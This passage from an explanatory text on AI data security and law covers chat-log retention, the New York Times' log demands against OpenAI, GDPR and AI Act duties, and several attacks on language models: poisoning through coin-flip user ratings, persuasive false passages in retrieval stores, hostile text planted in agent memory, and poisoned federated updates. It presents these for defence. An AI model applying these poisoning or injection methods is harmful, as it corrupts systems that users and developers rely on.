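A 1% random sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one conversation from an attack of ten, and about a 99% chance for an attack of 500. Sampling can therefore reveal a large distillation campaign but would probably miss a careful individual. The bank could keep every flagged query and a 1% random sample of the rest. With the numbers in the earlier example, that would be about 11,000 queries a day instead of a million, and the random sample would help staff estimate how often the monitor misses a common problem.

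**Separate keys** mean encrypting each day's logs with a different key and keeping the keys in a different system from the logs. Destroying a day's key makes all copies of that day's logs unreadable, including forgotten backups. If the bank uses one key per customer instead, it can erase a single customer's conversations the same way. Encryption doesn't protect the logs if the database decrypts records for anyone who asks, so it would have helped with an open database like DeepSeek's only if readers had needed keys stored elsewhere. Searching a month of logs also takes longer, because the program has to fetch 30 keys and decrypt everything first.

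**Logging reviewers' access** records who opened which conversation, when and why. An authorised employee can still read about a neighbour, but is more likely to be caught. The bank can show reviewers a redacted version first and require a colleague's approval only for the full text, so that waiting for approval doesn't delay the review of every alarm. The access log should contain record numbers and not the text, which would make the log another copy of the conversations.

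### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A lawsuit can override a company's promise to delete logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of articles. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced their work. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company's normal policy is to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days unless legal or security reasons require it to keep them.

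In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI's later replies did not show that it had taken such steps or would do so without an order. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) therefore directed the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

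OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its promises to users. It said that it stored the data in a separate system, which only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations. A bank might protect sensitive logs in the same way, but OpenAI was still keeping data that users had asked it to delete.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), whose terms the two sides had agreed. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

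The dispute then turned to whether OpenAI had to hand over the logs. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, and refused to reconsider in December 2025. OpenAI had wanted to search for conversations involving the publishers and produce only those. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that district judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders in January 2026.

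The law firm Pearl Cohen explains that Stein considered users' privacy interests weaker than those of people whose phone calls were secretly recorded, because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. He also relied on safeguards, including a cut in the sample from billions of logs to 20 million. A smaller sample affects fewer people but does not protect those whose conversations are in it.

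The two sides next argued about redaction. In a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, the publishers say that its first version of the sample contained more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 for each of the 20 million conversations (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, a week before the period for gathering evidence ended. The publishers complain that even this version hides some of their own names and web domains, which they need to search for. The bank can avoid a similar problem by deciding what an investigator would search for before it configures the redaction program.

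The publishers also allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and had to replace more than a million of the conversations chosen for the sample. They say the company had compressed tens of billions of others, which made them unsearchable. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the motion.

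In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections of logs, of 78 million and 10 million, which the company had copied for its own evaluations. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her instruction that both sides agree on a way to de-identify them. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. A company that keeps an extra, de-identified set of logs for research should therefore include it in its retention schedule.

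The two sides still disagree about what the 20 million conversations show. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in them, or about one in 830,000. The publishers say the deletions and substitutions have skewed the sample, and they want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it. If the figure is right, further sampling would work poorly for such rare events, because a 1% sample of those conversations would have only a 21% chance of containing any of the 24. As of 2 November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on their main claims (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

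Other AI companies face similar demands. OpenAI says that Anthropic was willing to produce five million users' conversations in a separate case.

The preservation order did not affect OpenAI's business customers with zero-data-retention agreements, because the company never logs their prompts or answers. The bank could seek such an agreement if it used an outside supplier's model for its chatbot. The supplier would then have no stored conversations to leak or hand over, but it could not help the bank reconstruct an attack. The bank would need its own logs for that, with limits on what they contain and who may read them.

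## When live data are used for training

The logs a bank keeps for investigations also contain customers' questions and its models' mistakes, so developers often want to train on them. But once live data are used for training, anyone who can use the product can supply training data without breaking into the training zone. In an early example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launching it on Twitter in March 2016, because users had got it to post racist messages.

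### Six routes from production to later behaviour

Some routes change the model's weights, while others change only its input. The timings in the table are typical and vary between products.

| Route | Do the weights change? | How soon? | Can one user's input affect others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Yes | At the next release, often weeks or months later | Yes, everyone who uses the new model |
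| User ratings | Yes, once the developer trains on them | At the next release | Yes, everyone who uses the new model |
| Continuous learning | Yes | Within seconds or hours | Yes, unless each user has a separate model |
| Customer fine-tuning | Yes, in that customer's version | Hours or days after the customer supplies the data | Yes, but normally only people who use that customer's version |
| Retrieval store | No | As soon as the system indexes the document | Yes, anyone whose question brings up the document |
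| Agent memory | No | Usually in the next session | Only if users share a memory, or the agent acts on other people's affairs |

Continuous learning leaves the least time for checks. According to a 2025 European Union report, a system that keeps training on live data also needs continuous validation and testing. The first update also invalidates the signature from the release gate. The bank can avoid this by collecting updates in a separate copy and sending that copy through the gate every week. Attackers can also watch how a continuously trained model responds and adjust their next input. The 2025 paper *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* develops a way to certify how well a learning system withstands such adaptive poisoning, and tests the method on a simple model that learns from ratings of answers.

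In customer fine-tuning, a supplier trains a version of its model on examples that one customer provides. Other customers don't normally use that version, but everyone in the customer's organisation may. If a bank fine-tunes its chatbot on letters from the mortgage department, staff in other departments may be able to extract details from those letters. The bank should also ask whether the supplier can reuse the examples. OpenAI lets business customers share their fine-tuning data to improve its models, but this option is off by default.

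### A fraud model that shapes its own training data

Scheduled retraining can go wrong even without an attacker, because the old model affects the labels used to train the new one. When the bank's model blocks a payment, nobody loses money or complains, so the bank may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. Suppose the model blocks 1,000 payments in a month and 300 of them are honest. If the bank labels all 1,000 as fraud, the next model learns the same 300 mistakes. If the bank leaves them out, the next model is trained on few examples of the fraud that the old model caught. The bank can get better labels by having analysts contact a random sample of the customers whose payments it blocked.

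Payments that the model accepts cause a different problem. If customers take up to 60 days to report fraud and the bank trains on payments ten days after they are made, it will label some fraudulent payments as legitimate. Fraudsters can also create false labels deliberately by opening a few accounts, paying a shop they control the same unusual amount several times, and never reporting the payments as fraud. The bank's systems then record these payments as legitimate, so the fraudsters can plant the backdoor from the earlier example without access to the training data.

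### Poisoning through user ratings

People who rate a chatbot's answers have less control over the training data than someone who can edit a file, because the model writes the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) describes a way around this limit. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and make a true statement if it lands on heads or a false one if tails. The attacker then gives false statements a thumbs up and true ones a thumbs down.

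The coin matters because training changes little when the model is already certain. In a simplified case with two possible answers, rewarding an answer of probability p raises its score in proportion to 1 − p. The attacker can reward the false answer only when it appears, which happens with probability p, so the average push per attempt is proportional to

p × (1 − p).

This is largest at p = ½, where it equals 0.25. If the model gave the false answer 99% of the time, the push would be only about 0.01.

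Hillel and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 rated answers, of which 10% were poisoned. Some of the poisoned answers described an invented animal, the "wag", as real. Asked to choose between a true and a false statement about such inventions, the trained model chose the false one 51% of the time, up from 5% before training. Adding the target question to the coin-flip prompt raised the rate to 65%. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed.

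In a separate experiment with false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time. It already did so 34% of the time without poisoning, because it often guessed wrong about such news. The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share, as in the 250-document study.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. Even with 2,000 of 5,000 ratings poisoned, the model did not repeat the claims about invented animals or the false news. With 5,000 of 10,000 ratings poisoned, 16% of its answers were poisoned. The exception was insecure programming, where the model left out a basic security check in 60% of its programs after only 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than replacing what it knows.

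The training method also seems to matter. Most of the experiments trained the model on single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the false claim appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, but 11% is far below 65%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found that a preference poisoned through DPO only partly carried over to the answers a model wrote, even with 10% of the pairs poisoned. Ratings can therefore shift a model's behaviour, but multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how much a few hundred ratings would change ordinary conversations.

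### Why retrieval stores need the protection given to training data

OWASP wants the same controls for documents in a retrieval store as for training data because both can serve the same purpose. The bank could teach a chatbot about its products by fine-tuning it on product documents, or it could leave the weights alone and add the relevant documents to each prompt. The second method is cheaper, but the documents control how the model behaves in both cases. OWASP extends this argument to system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model. For agents, it also recommends version control, restricted access and integrity checks for feedback datasets and configuration files.

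An experiment on poisoned retrieval supports the part of the argument that concerns tampering. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) used 921 factual questions and a store of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, Korn added one passage that supported a chosen wrong answer. Some of these passages just stated the wrong answer. Others began with the question, so that the search would find them, and claimed that the correct answer was a mistake found in many outdated sources.

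Korn compared four systems built on the same language model. The first reads ten passages and answers. The second gives each passage to a separate copy of the model and lets the copies debate. The third is an agent that can search again, and the fourth uses programs to work through a set of related passages, typically about 2,600. The attack figures cover only questions that the system answered correctly without the attack and for which its search found the false passage.

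| System | Correct answers without an attack | Fooled by a simple false passage | Fooled by a persuasive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Agent that can search again | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Large-scale reading | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

One passage in 2.68 million is about 0.00004% of the store, but its share of the passages that the system reads matters more, and that was one in ten for a single search. The attacker had to know the exact question in advance, and Korn tested only questions whose right answer was also in the store. A bank's customers ask the same questions about fees and limits every day, so an attacker could easily predict some of them.

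Defences can introduce new errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, asked the same questions with and without poisoned documents, and with and without a defence. The defences stopped some attacks but sometimes produced the attacker's answer where it had not appeared without them. The bank should therefore count new errors as well as prevented attacks when it tests a defence.

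OWASP's comparison with training data is less exact for privacy. A trained model may have memorised only fragments of a document, but a retrieval system puts whole passages into the prompt, where a user can ask the model to repeat them. The search program should therefore return only documents that the person asking is allowed to open. Documents are also easier to remove from a retrieval system than from a trained model, since they stop affecting answers as soon as the system removes them from the index and deletes any saved copies. The bank can also keep customers' letters out of the shared store, so that one customer's text never reaches another's conversation.

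### One bad entry in an agent's memory

An agent with memory saves notes after each session and reads the relevant ones at the start of the next. If it saves a hostile instruction from an email, the instruction can return after the email is gone. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with five memory systems. Its benchmark contains 155 runs, each a series of tasks such as handling messages or making payments. In most tests, the only attack was hostile text added to one tool result in the first session. The paper then counted how many later tasks the agent carried out as the attacker wanted.

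The table covers 93 runs in which all the tasks were of the same kind. For the optimised attack, a second language model repeatedly rewrote the hostile text to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, basic attack | Later tasks affected, optimised attack | Runs affected at least once, optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
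| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

All five systems usually stored the hostile text, but they differed in how often they retrieved it. Graphiti stored almost every attack, yet its search returned short facts that often left out the hostile instruction.

The attack succeeded more often in later tasks than in the sessions where the optimised text first appeared. With A-MEM, for example, it succeeded in 19.4% of first sessions and 44.0% of later tasks. Staff who checked only the session in which the email arrived would have missed most of the harm.

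Deleting the original note may not end the attack, because an agent that follows a hostile instruction can write new notes about having done so. When A-MEM retrieved optimised hostile text, 63% of the sessions included at least one of these later notes. Each note therefore needs a record of the session and source it came from, so that staff can also find any notes that resulted from it.

The attack was weaker when Yang and colleagues loaded about 48 ordinary conversations into memory and then ran longer series of mixed tasks. The share of later tasks affected fell to between zero for Letta and 5.3% for Memora, although 45.2% of Memora's runs still contained at least one successful attack. Results from empty memories therefore overstate the danger to an assistant that somebody has used for months. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly criticises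 an earlier attack, whose success rates of over 70% came largely from idealised settings.

Companies already try to influence assistants' memories for advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI", which opened the user's assistant with a prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, and reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It advises users to check their assistant's saved memories and delete any they do not recognise.

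Such an entry normally affects only the person who clicked. If users share a memory, one person's entry can reach the others, and private details can leak the same way. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a shared search that returned another user's entries. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes sharing useful experience between users while keeping personal preferences separate, and calls for consent and safeguards in real products. The bank's chatbot has little need for shared memory, so the bank can store each customer's notes separately and use ordinary software to check who owns them.

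Limiting what an agent remembers also helps protect it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents that save and retrieve notes freely are better at long tasks but easier to poison, and that existing defences against prompt injection only partly address the problem. The bank could let its chatbot remember a customer's preferred language but never a payment instruction.

### A controlled path back to training

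The bank can send live data through seven steps before training on them:

1. **Consent check.** A program removes items from customers who have not agreed to this use, or whose data the bank has no other legal basis to use. It checks again just before training, because customers can change their minds.
2. **Quarantine.** The remaining items go to an area that no training job can read.
3. **Removal of personal data.** A program deletes or replaces names, account numbers and other details before reviewers see the text.
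4. **Limits per account.** The bank keeps at most a fixed number of items from each account, chosen at random.
5. **Review.** Staff examine a random sample, along with subjects that have suddenly become more common.
6. **Delay.** The items wait for a month or more, so that complaints and reports of hostile accounts can arrive.
7. **New release check.** The retrained model goes through the whole release gate, including tests on data that users could not have influenced.

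Quarantine and delay make mistakes easier to correct. If the bank discovers a group of hostile accounts after three weeks, it can delete their items from quarantine, whereas removing their influence from a trained model could require retraining.

The limit per account has the clearest effect on the numbers. Suppose the bank collects 1 million honest ratings and 50 hostile accounts send k ratings each. The hostile share is

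50k / (1,000,000 + 50k).

At 2,000 ratings per account, the attackers supply 100,000, or about 9% of the total. A limit of ten ratings per account cuts this to 500, or about 0.05%.

Those 500 may still matter if their absolute number is more important than their proportion of the data, since Hillel and colleagues needed only 100 for a clear effect in multiple-choice tests. But 500 in a million is one-twentieth of the lowest proportion they described, so the danger is plausible but unproven at this scale.

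The hostile ratings may also all concern one subject. If only 1,000 honest ratings mention a payment company and all 500 hostile ones praise it, the attackers supply a third of the ratings about that company. A 1% random sample of all the ratings would contain only about five of the 500, which reviewers could easily overlook among 10,000 others. Counting the ratings for each subject would make a sudden increase in ratings about one company much easier to notice.

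Attackers can also open more accounts. With a limit of ten ratings per account, they would need 10,000 accounts to send 100,000 ratings again, and the distillation campaigns against Claude used about 24,000 accounts. The limit therefore works better if the bank counts ratings only from established customers, whose identities it has already checked, than if anyone can register with an email address.

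### Federated learning

The bank may be able to avoid collecting some live data at all. In federated learning, a server sends a model to many users' devices, and each device trains it on local data. The devices send back only their updates, which are the changes to the weights. The server combines these into a new model and repeats the process. If phone k has n_k training examples and finishes with weights w_k, a common rule is

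w ← Σ (n_k / N) × w_k,

where N is the total number of examples. The bank's app could use this to learn how customers normally behave without copying their activity to a server. Several banks could also train a joint fraud model without exchanging their payment records.

The raw data stay where they are, but the updates can reveal some of them. For the logistic regression described earlier, the slope of the loss on one payment is (p − y)x for the weights and p − y for the constant. Anyone who sees both can divide the first by the second to get x, the payment's exact details. An update based on many payments mixes them, which makes recovery harder. The European Union report says reconstruction is difficult and works for only a fraction of the training data, but warns against assuming that updates are anonymous. OWASP adds that a dishonest server can send out altered weights designed to isolate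 a user's data. Overall, it says, the risk of all the data leaking is lower, but the risk of some leaking is higher.

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose phones A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and 4, and their secret numbers are 7 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 4 for B and C. They send

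A: 3 + 7 + 2 = 12, B: 5 − 7 + 4 = 2, C: 4 − 2 − 4 = −2.

The server receives only 12, 2 and −2, but their sum is 12, the same as 3 + 5 + 4. Real systems do this for every weight, using much larger random numbers.

The server still learns the total, and so does anyone who receives it. Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* that participants who work together can subtract their own updates from the total. If A and B do so in the example, they learn that C's update is 4. Large groups make this harder, and differentially private training can limit what the total reveals about any one person. Neither protects the data on a hacked phone.

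Poisoning is harder to detect in federated learning than in central training because the server never sees the examples, so it cannot check their labels, compare sources or look for duplicates. The European Union report says that looking for unusual updates can usually reduce data poisoning. But *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), a study of attack detection in water plants, found that training on false data produced updates that looked normal and got past most of the methods meant to resist hostile participants. The exception was a method that required the server to hold its own clean dataset.

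With secure aggregation, the server cannot even see individual updates. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes this as a conflict between privacy and the information needed to filter updates. In a group of 1,000 phones with equal influence, a hostile phone can multiply its update by 1,000 to cancel out the averaging. A server that sees each update could reject one that large, but with secure aggregation it would need extra cryptography to do so.

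*Fast, Private, and Protected*, a 2025 paper, describes a partial defense in which participants test each combined model on their own data and report the loss. The server uses these results to adjust the reputations of the contributors to that model. The tests can reveal an attack that makes the model worse in general, but they would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in anyone's test data.

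### OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms on user chats

When a bank's employees use an outside chatbot, the supplier's terms determine whether their conversations become training data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on chats from its services for individuals unless the user opts out. Opting out covers only new conversations. The company does not train on temporary chats, and it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data.

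If a user gives an answer a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. An employee who rates one reply could therefore make everything pasted into that chat earlier available for training.

In 2025, Anthropic changed its rules for training on users' chats. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as giving users a choice, while Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out consent. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. It does not use deleted conversations for future training, and it filters or disguises sensitive data.

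Anthropic also makes exceptions. It keeps feedback for five years and may train on it. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models its safety team uses to enforce its rules.

By default, neither company trains on data from its business services. OpenAI does so only if an organisation opts in. Anthropic makes an exception for feedback. Its *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company may train on chats that commercial users report through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The bank should therefore give its staff business accounts, block personal ones on work computers, and either turn off the rating buttons or tell staff not to use them on conversations that contain customers' data.

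## Legal duties in development and deployment

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, needs a legal basis for each purpose, including training a model. Consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest" can provide that basis. Neither a supplier's terms nor a bank's privacy notice is enough to make training on personal data lawful.

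*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), is the main guidance on how this applies to AI. The EDPB brings together the national regulators that enforce the GDPR. It wrote the opinion for those regulators, who still decide individual cases.

### One legal test for each phase

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) counts everything before a model's deployment as development, including writing code, collecting and preparing data, and training. Deployment covers the model's use and any later operations. The two phases can be separate processing activities with separate purposes, but they don't have to be. A bank that trains a fraud model on old payments and then scores new ones uses different data, partly about different people, in each phase, so it would be wise to justify each separately.

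A controller that relies on legitimate interest has to pass a three-step test. The table applies it to the bank.

| Step | Training on old payments | Scoring new payments |
|---|---|---|
| The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real | Developing a system to detect fraud, one of the EDPB's own examples | Stopping fraud as it happens |
| The processing is necessary | Would fewer records, or less detailed ones, work as well? | Does the score depend on every field the bank sends? |
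| People's interests and rights do not outweigh it | Did customers expect this use? Could the model reveal their payments? | Could a wrong score leave someone unable to pay? |

The bank has a good argument that it needs real payment records rather than synthetic ones, but the necessity requirement also limits how much data it can use. If three years of records train the model as well as seven, the bank cannot justify using the other four.

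In the balancing step, the EDPB warns that using financial data can seriously affect people, and that mentioning AI development in a privacy policy does not prove that customers expected it. In deployment, the balance can also depend on whether a user's input only adjusts that user's own service or changes the model for everyone. A bank that reuses customers' chats for training therefore has more to justify than one that uses them only to reply.

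Safeguards can tip the balance only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. In development, a controller could replace real names with invented ones, offer an unconditional opt-out, or wait between collecting data and training on them so that people have time to object. The delay suggested earlier as a defence against hostile accounts could also provide this time. In deployment, the EDPB suggests output filters and quicker ways to have personal data erased. Whenever a controller relies on legitimate interest, people also have a right to object on grounds specific to their situation.

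Processing sensitive data, such as health records, requires a further exception. The opinion cites a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on data collected as a block, though it does not analyse these rules. Under that judgment, if the items cannot be separated at collection and one of them is sensitive, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole block unless an exception applies. This could matter to the bank, since a payment to a clinic may reveal an illness.

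### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If a model's weights are anonymous, running the model does not process the personal data of the people in its training set. The EDPB rejects the idea that this is true of every model. A model built to provide personal data about people in its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous. For other models, two likelihoods must both be insignificant for every person whose data went into training:

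- that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, even by accident.

Regulators have to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, along with their cost and the available technology. A model that anyone can download therefore needs to withstand more attacks than one that only employees can access. Output filters can help only with the second condition, since they leave the weights unchanged.

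The controller has to supply evidence that the model is anonymous. The EDPB lists the choice of data sources, privacy-preserving training, audits, and tests for membership inference and extraction as possible evidence. It warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. The regulator may find that the controller has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance if the controller's documents don't convince it that the measures worked.

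The opinion gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant". A low average success rate for attacks does not show that a model meets the condition, because the condition applies to each person and outliers are the easiest to expose. Differential privacy fits the condition better than most other safeguards because, when the bank applies it per customer with a small ε, it limits the risk for every person. The opinion also mentions the ratio of training data to parameters. A fraud model with 51 parameters and millions of training payments has little room for any one customer's details, so the case for treating it as anonymous is much stronger than for a chatbot fine-tuned on a few thousand letters.

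### Deploying a model trained on unlawful data

A regulator that finds unlawful training can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. Good provenance records could prevent the model's erasure because they let the developer identify the unlawful data and retrain without them. The EDPB describes three scenarios for how unlawful training affects deployment.

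Sometimes a company deploys a model that it trained unlawfully and that still contains personal data. An order to delete the data would also stop the company from using them in production. Without such an order, the regulator decides case by case whether the unlawful training also makes deployment unlawful. If the company relies on legitimate interest for deployment, its balancing test must take the earlier breach into account. Before release, the bank should check whether it had a legal basis for every training source and whether the people in the data could expect this use of the model.

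When a company deploys a model that another company trained, and the model still contains personal data, each company answers for its own processing. A bank that buys a chatbot must therefore make an appropriate assessment of whether the supplier trained the model lawfully. The EDPB suggests checking where the data came from, whether they came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has already found an infringement. The check should be more thorough when deployment poses greater risks to the people in the training data. The supplier may have to declare under the EU's AI Act that its system complies with data-protection law. Regulators can take this declaration into account, but it is not conclusive.

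If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it, and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training does not affect that operation. A deployer has to check the evidence of anonymity rather than rely on the supplier's word. A bank that feeds live payments into the model still needs a legal basis for processing them, but the earlier breach does not make that processing unlawful. Regulators can still act against the original training.

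### Personal data carried across in the weights

Critics have a serious argument against dividing legal duties by phase, because models can memorise personal data. If a model's weights contain such data, copying the weights to production copies the data too. A customer whose payment records were used to train the model is then affected every time it runs, even if they closed their account years ago. A developer might also try to escape the consequences of unlawful training by calling deployment a new activity with a new purpose.

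The EDPB accepts the factual part of this argument. It says personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though the parameters look nothing like the original records. The extraction experiments on novels support this, at least for text that appears many times in the training data.

A separate purpose adds a legal test without cancelling the earlier one. When deployment involves personal data from both people in the training data and current users, regulators have to consider the risks to each group separately. Unlawful training can also count against the lawfulness of deployment, as in the first two scenarios. This connection ends only if the model is anonymous, because it then carries no personal data from training into deployment.

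This answers the objection in principle, but it depends on someone correctly judging whether a model is anonymous. Because there is no numerical threshold, two regulators could disagree about the same model. A bank that buys a model usually cannot inspect the training data, so it may have to rely on documents written by the company with the strongest motive to conceal problems.

### The proposed GDPR article on AI training

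The EU has not yet changed the GDPR's rules on AI training, but a change is under negotiation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an article confirming that developers and operators of AI can rely on legitimate interest. Member states opposed it in a compromise text dated 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They have since accepted a version of it, now numbered Article 88bis, in the negotiating position that the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October.

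KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, explains that the article would cover both development and operation. Developers already often rely on legitimate interest, but its use for training has been legally disputed. The Council's text also has a narrow exception for sensitive data that end up in a training set incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

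The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. KIberblick says that the balancing test would remain, because it is part of the legal basis the article refers to. KIberblick's reading fits that reference better, but noyb correctly points out that the right to object, which the Council presents as a safeguard, already exists. If the balancing test remains, the bank would still have to carry it out for each phase.

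Another proposed article would help companies that buy pseudonymised records. The records would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people in them, but would become personal data again if the recipient passed them to someone who can. A contractor that trains a model on the bank's behalf would remain subject to the GDPR in any case. KIberblick reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, so the proposals could still change.

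### The AI Act's duties before and after release

The GDPR protects people whose data a model uses, whereas the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, whether or not they use personal data. Three of the AI Act's articles set the main duties on data, security and monitoring for high-risk systems.

| Article | What the provider must do | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible; record their origin; look for harmful bias | Development |
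| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness; protect against data poisoning, tampered pretrained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality | Both |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan | Deployment |

The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that builds a model for its own use can therefore be a provider as well as a deployer. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs. A fraud model creates a similar problem when its decisions distort the labels used to train the next model.

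High-risk systems fall into two groups. One contains systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education and access to essential services. The other contains AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Annex III includes models that score people's creditworthiness but excludes those used to detect financial fraud. These duties would therefore apply to a model that decides who gets a loan but not to the bank's fraud model.

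The requirements in Articles 10 and 15 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the new dates apply to the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 72 is in a different chapter. But those sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and the requirements that Article 72 monitoring is meant to check, so the monitoring duty will probably have little practical effect before the same dates.

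The Act already let providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias. In the amendments, the European Parliament and Council of the EU also extended this permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. A bank could therefore process sensitive data to check a live model for discrimination, as well as to check the training data, but only where strictly necessary. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments were in force by 29 July 2026.

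### California's different approach

California's Consumer Privacy Act requires a business to tell people what personal information it collects and why, keep its use proportionate to those purposes or compatible ones, and let people stop it from selling their information. The business does not have to establish a legal basis before it trains on that information. The Act exempts information that banks handle under federal financial-privacy law, so it matters more to an employer that scores job applicants than to a bank.

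Since January 2025, California law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". Like the EDPB, California therefore recognises that a model can carry personal information into deployment. The California wording concerns what a system can output, while the EDPB also considers what someone could extract directly from the weights.

California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, distinguish between training a system and using it. A business must assess the risks before it uses personal information to train a system for significant decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Using the system for those decisions also requires a risk assessment. Businesses that already use such a system have until 1 January 2027 to give people notice and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. An employer in California can start training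 once it has given notice and completed its assessment, while one in the EU also needs a legal basis that covers the training.

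## Choosing and combining controls for the two phases

Laws such as the GDPR and the AI Act require appropriate security but mostly let organisations choose the measures. Two American catalogues can help with that choice, although they divide controls between the two phases differently.

### The NIST and RAND catalogues

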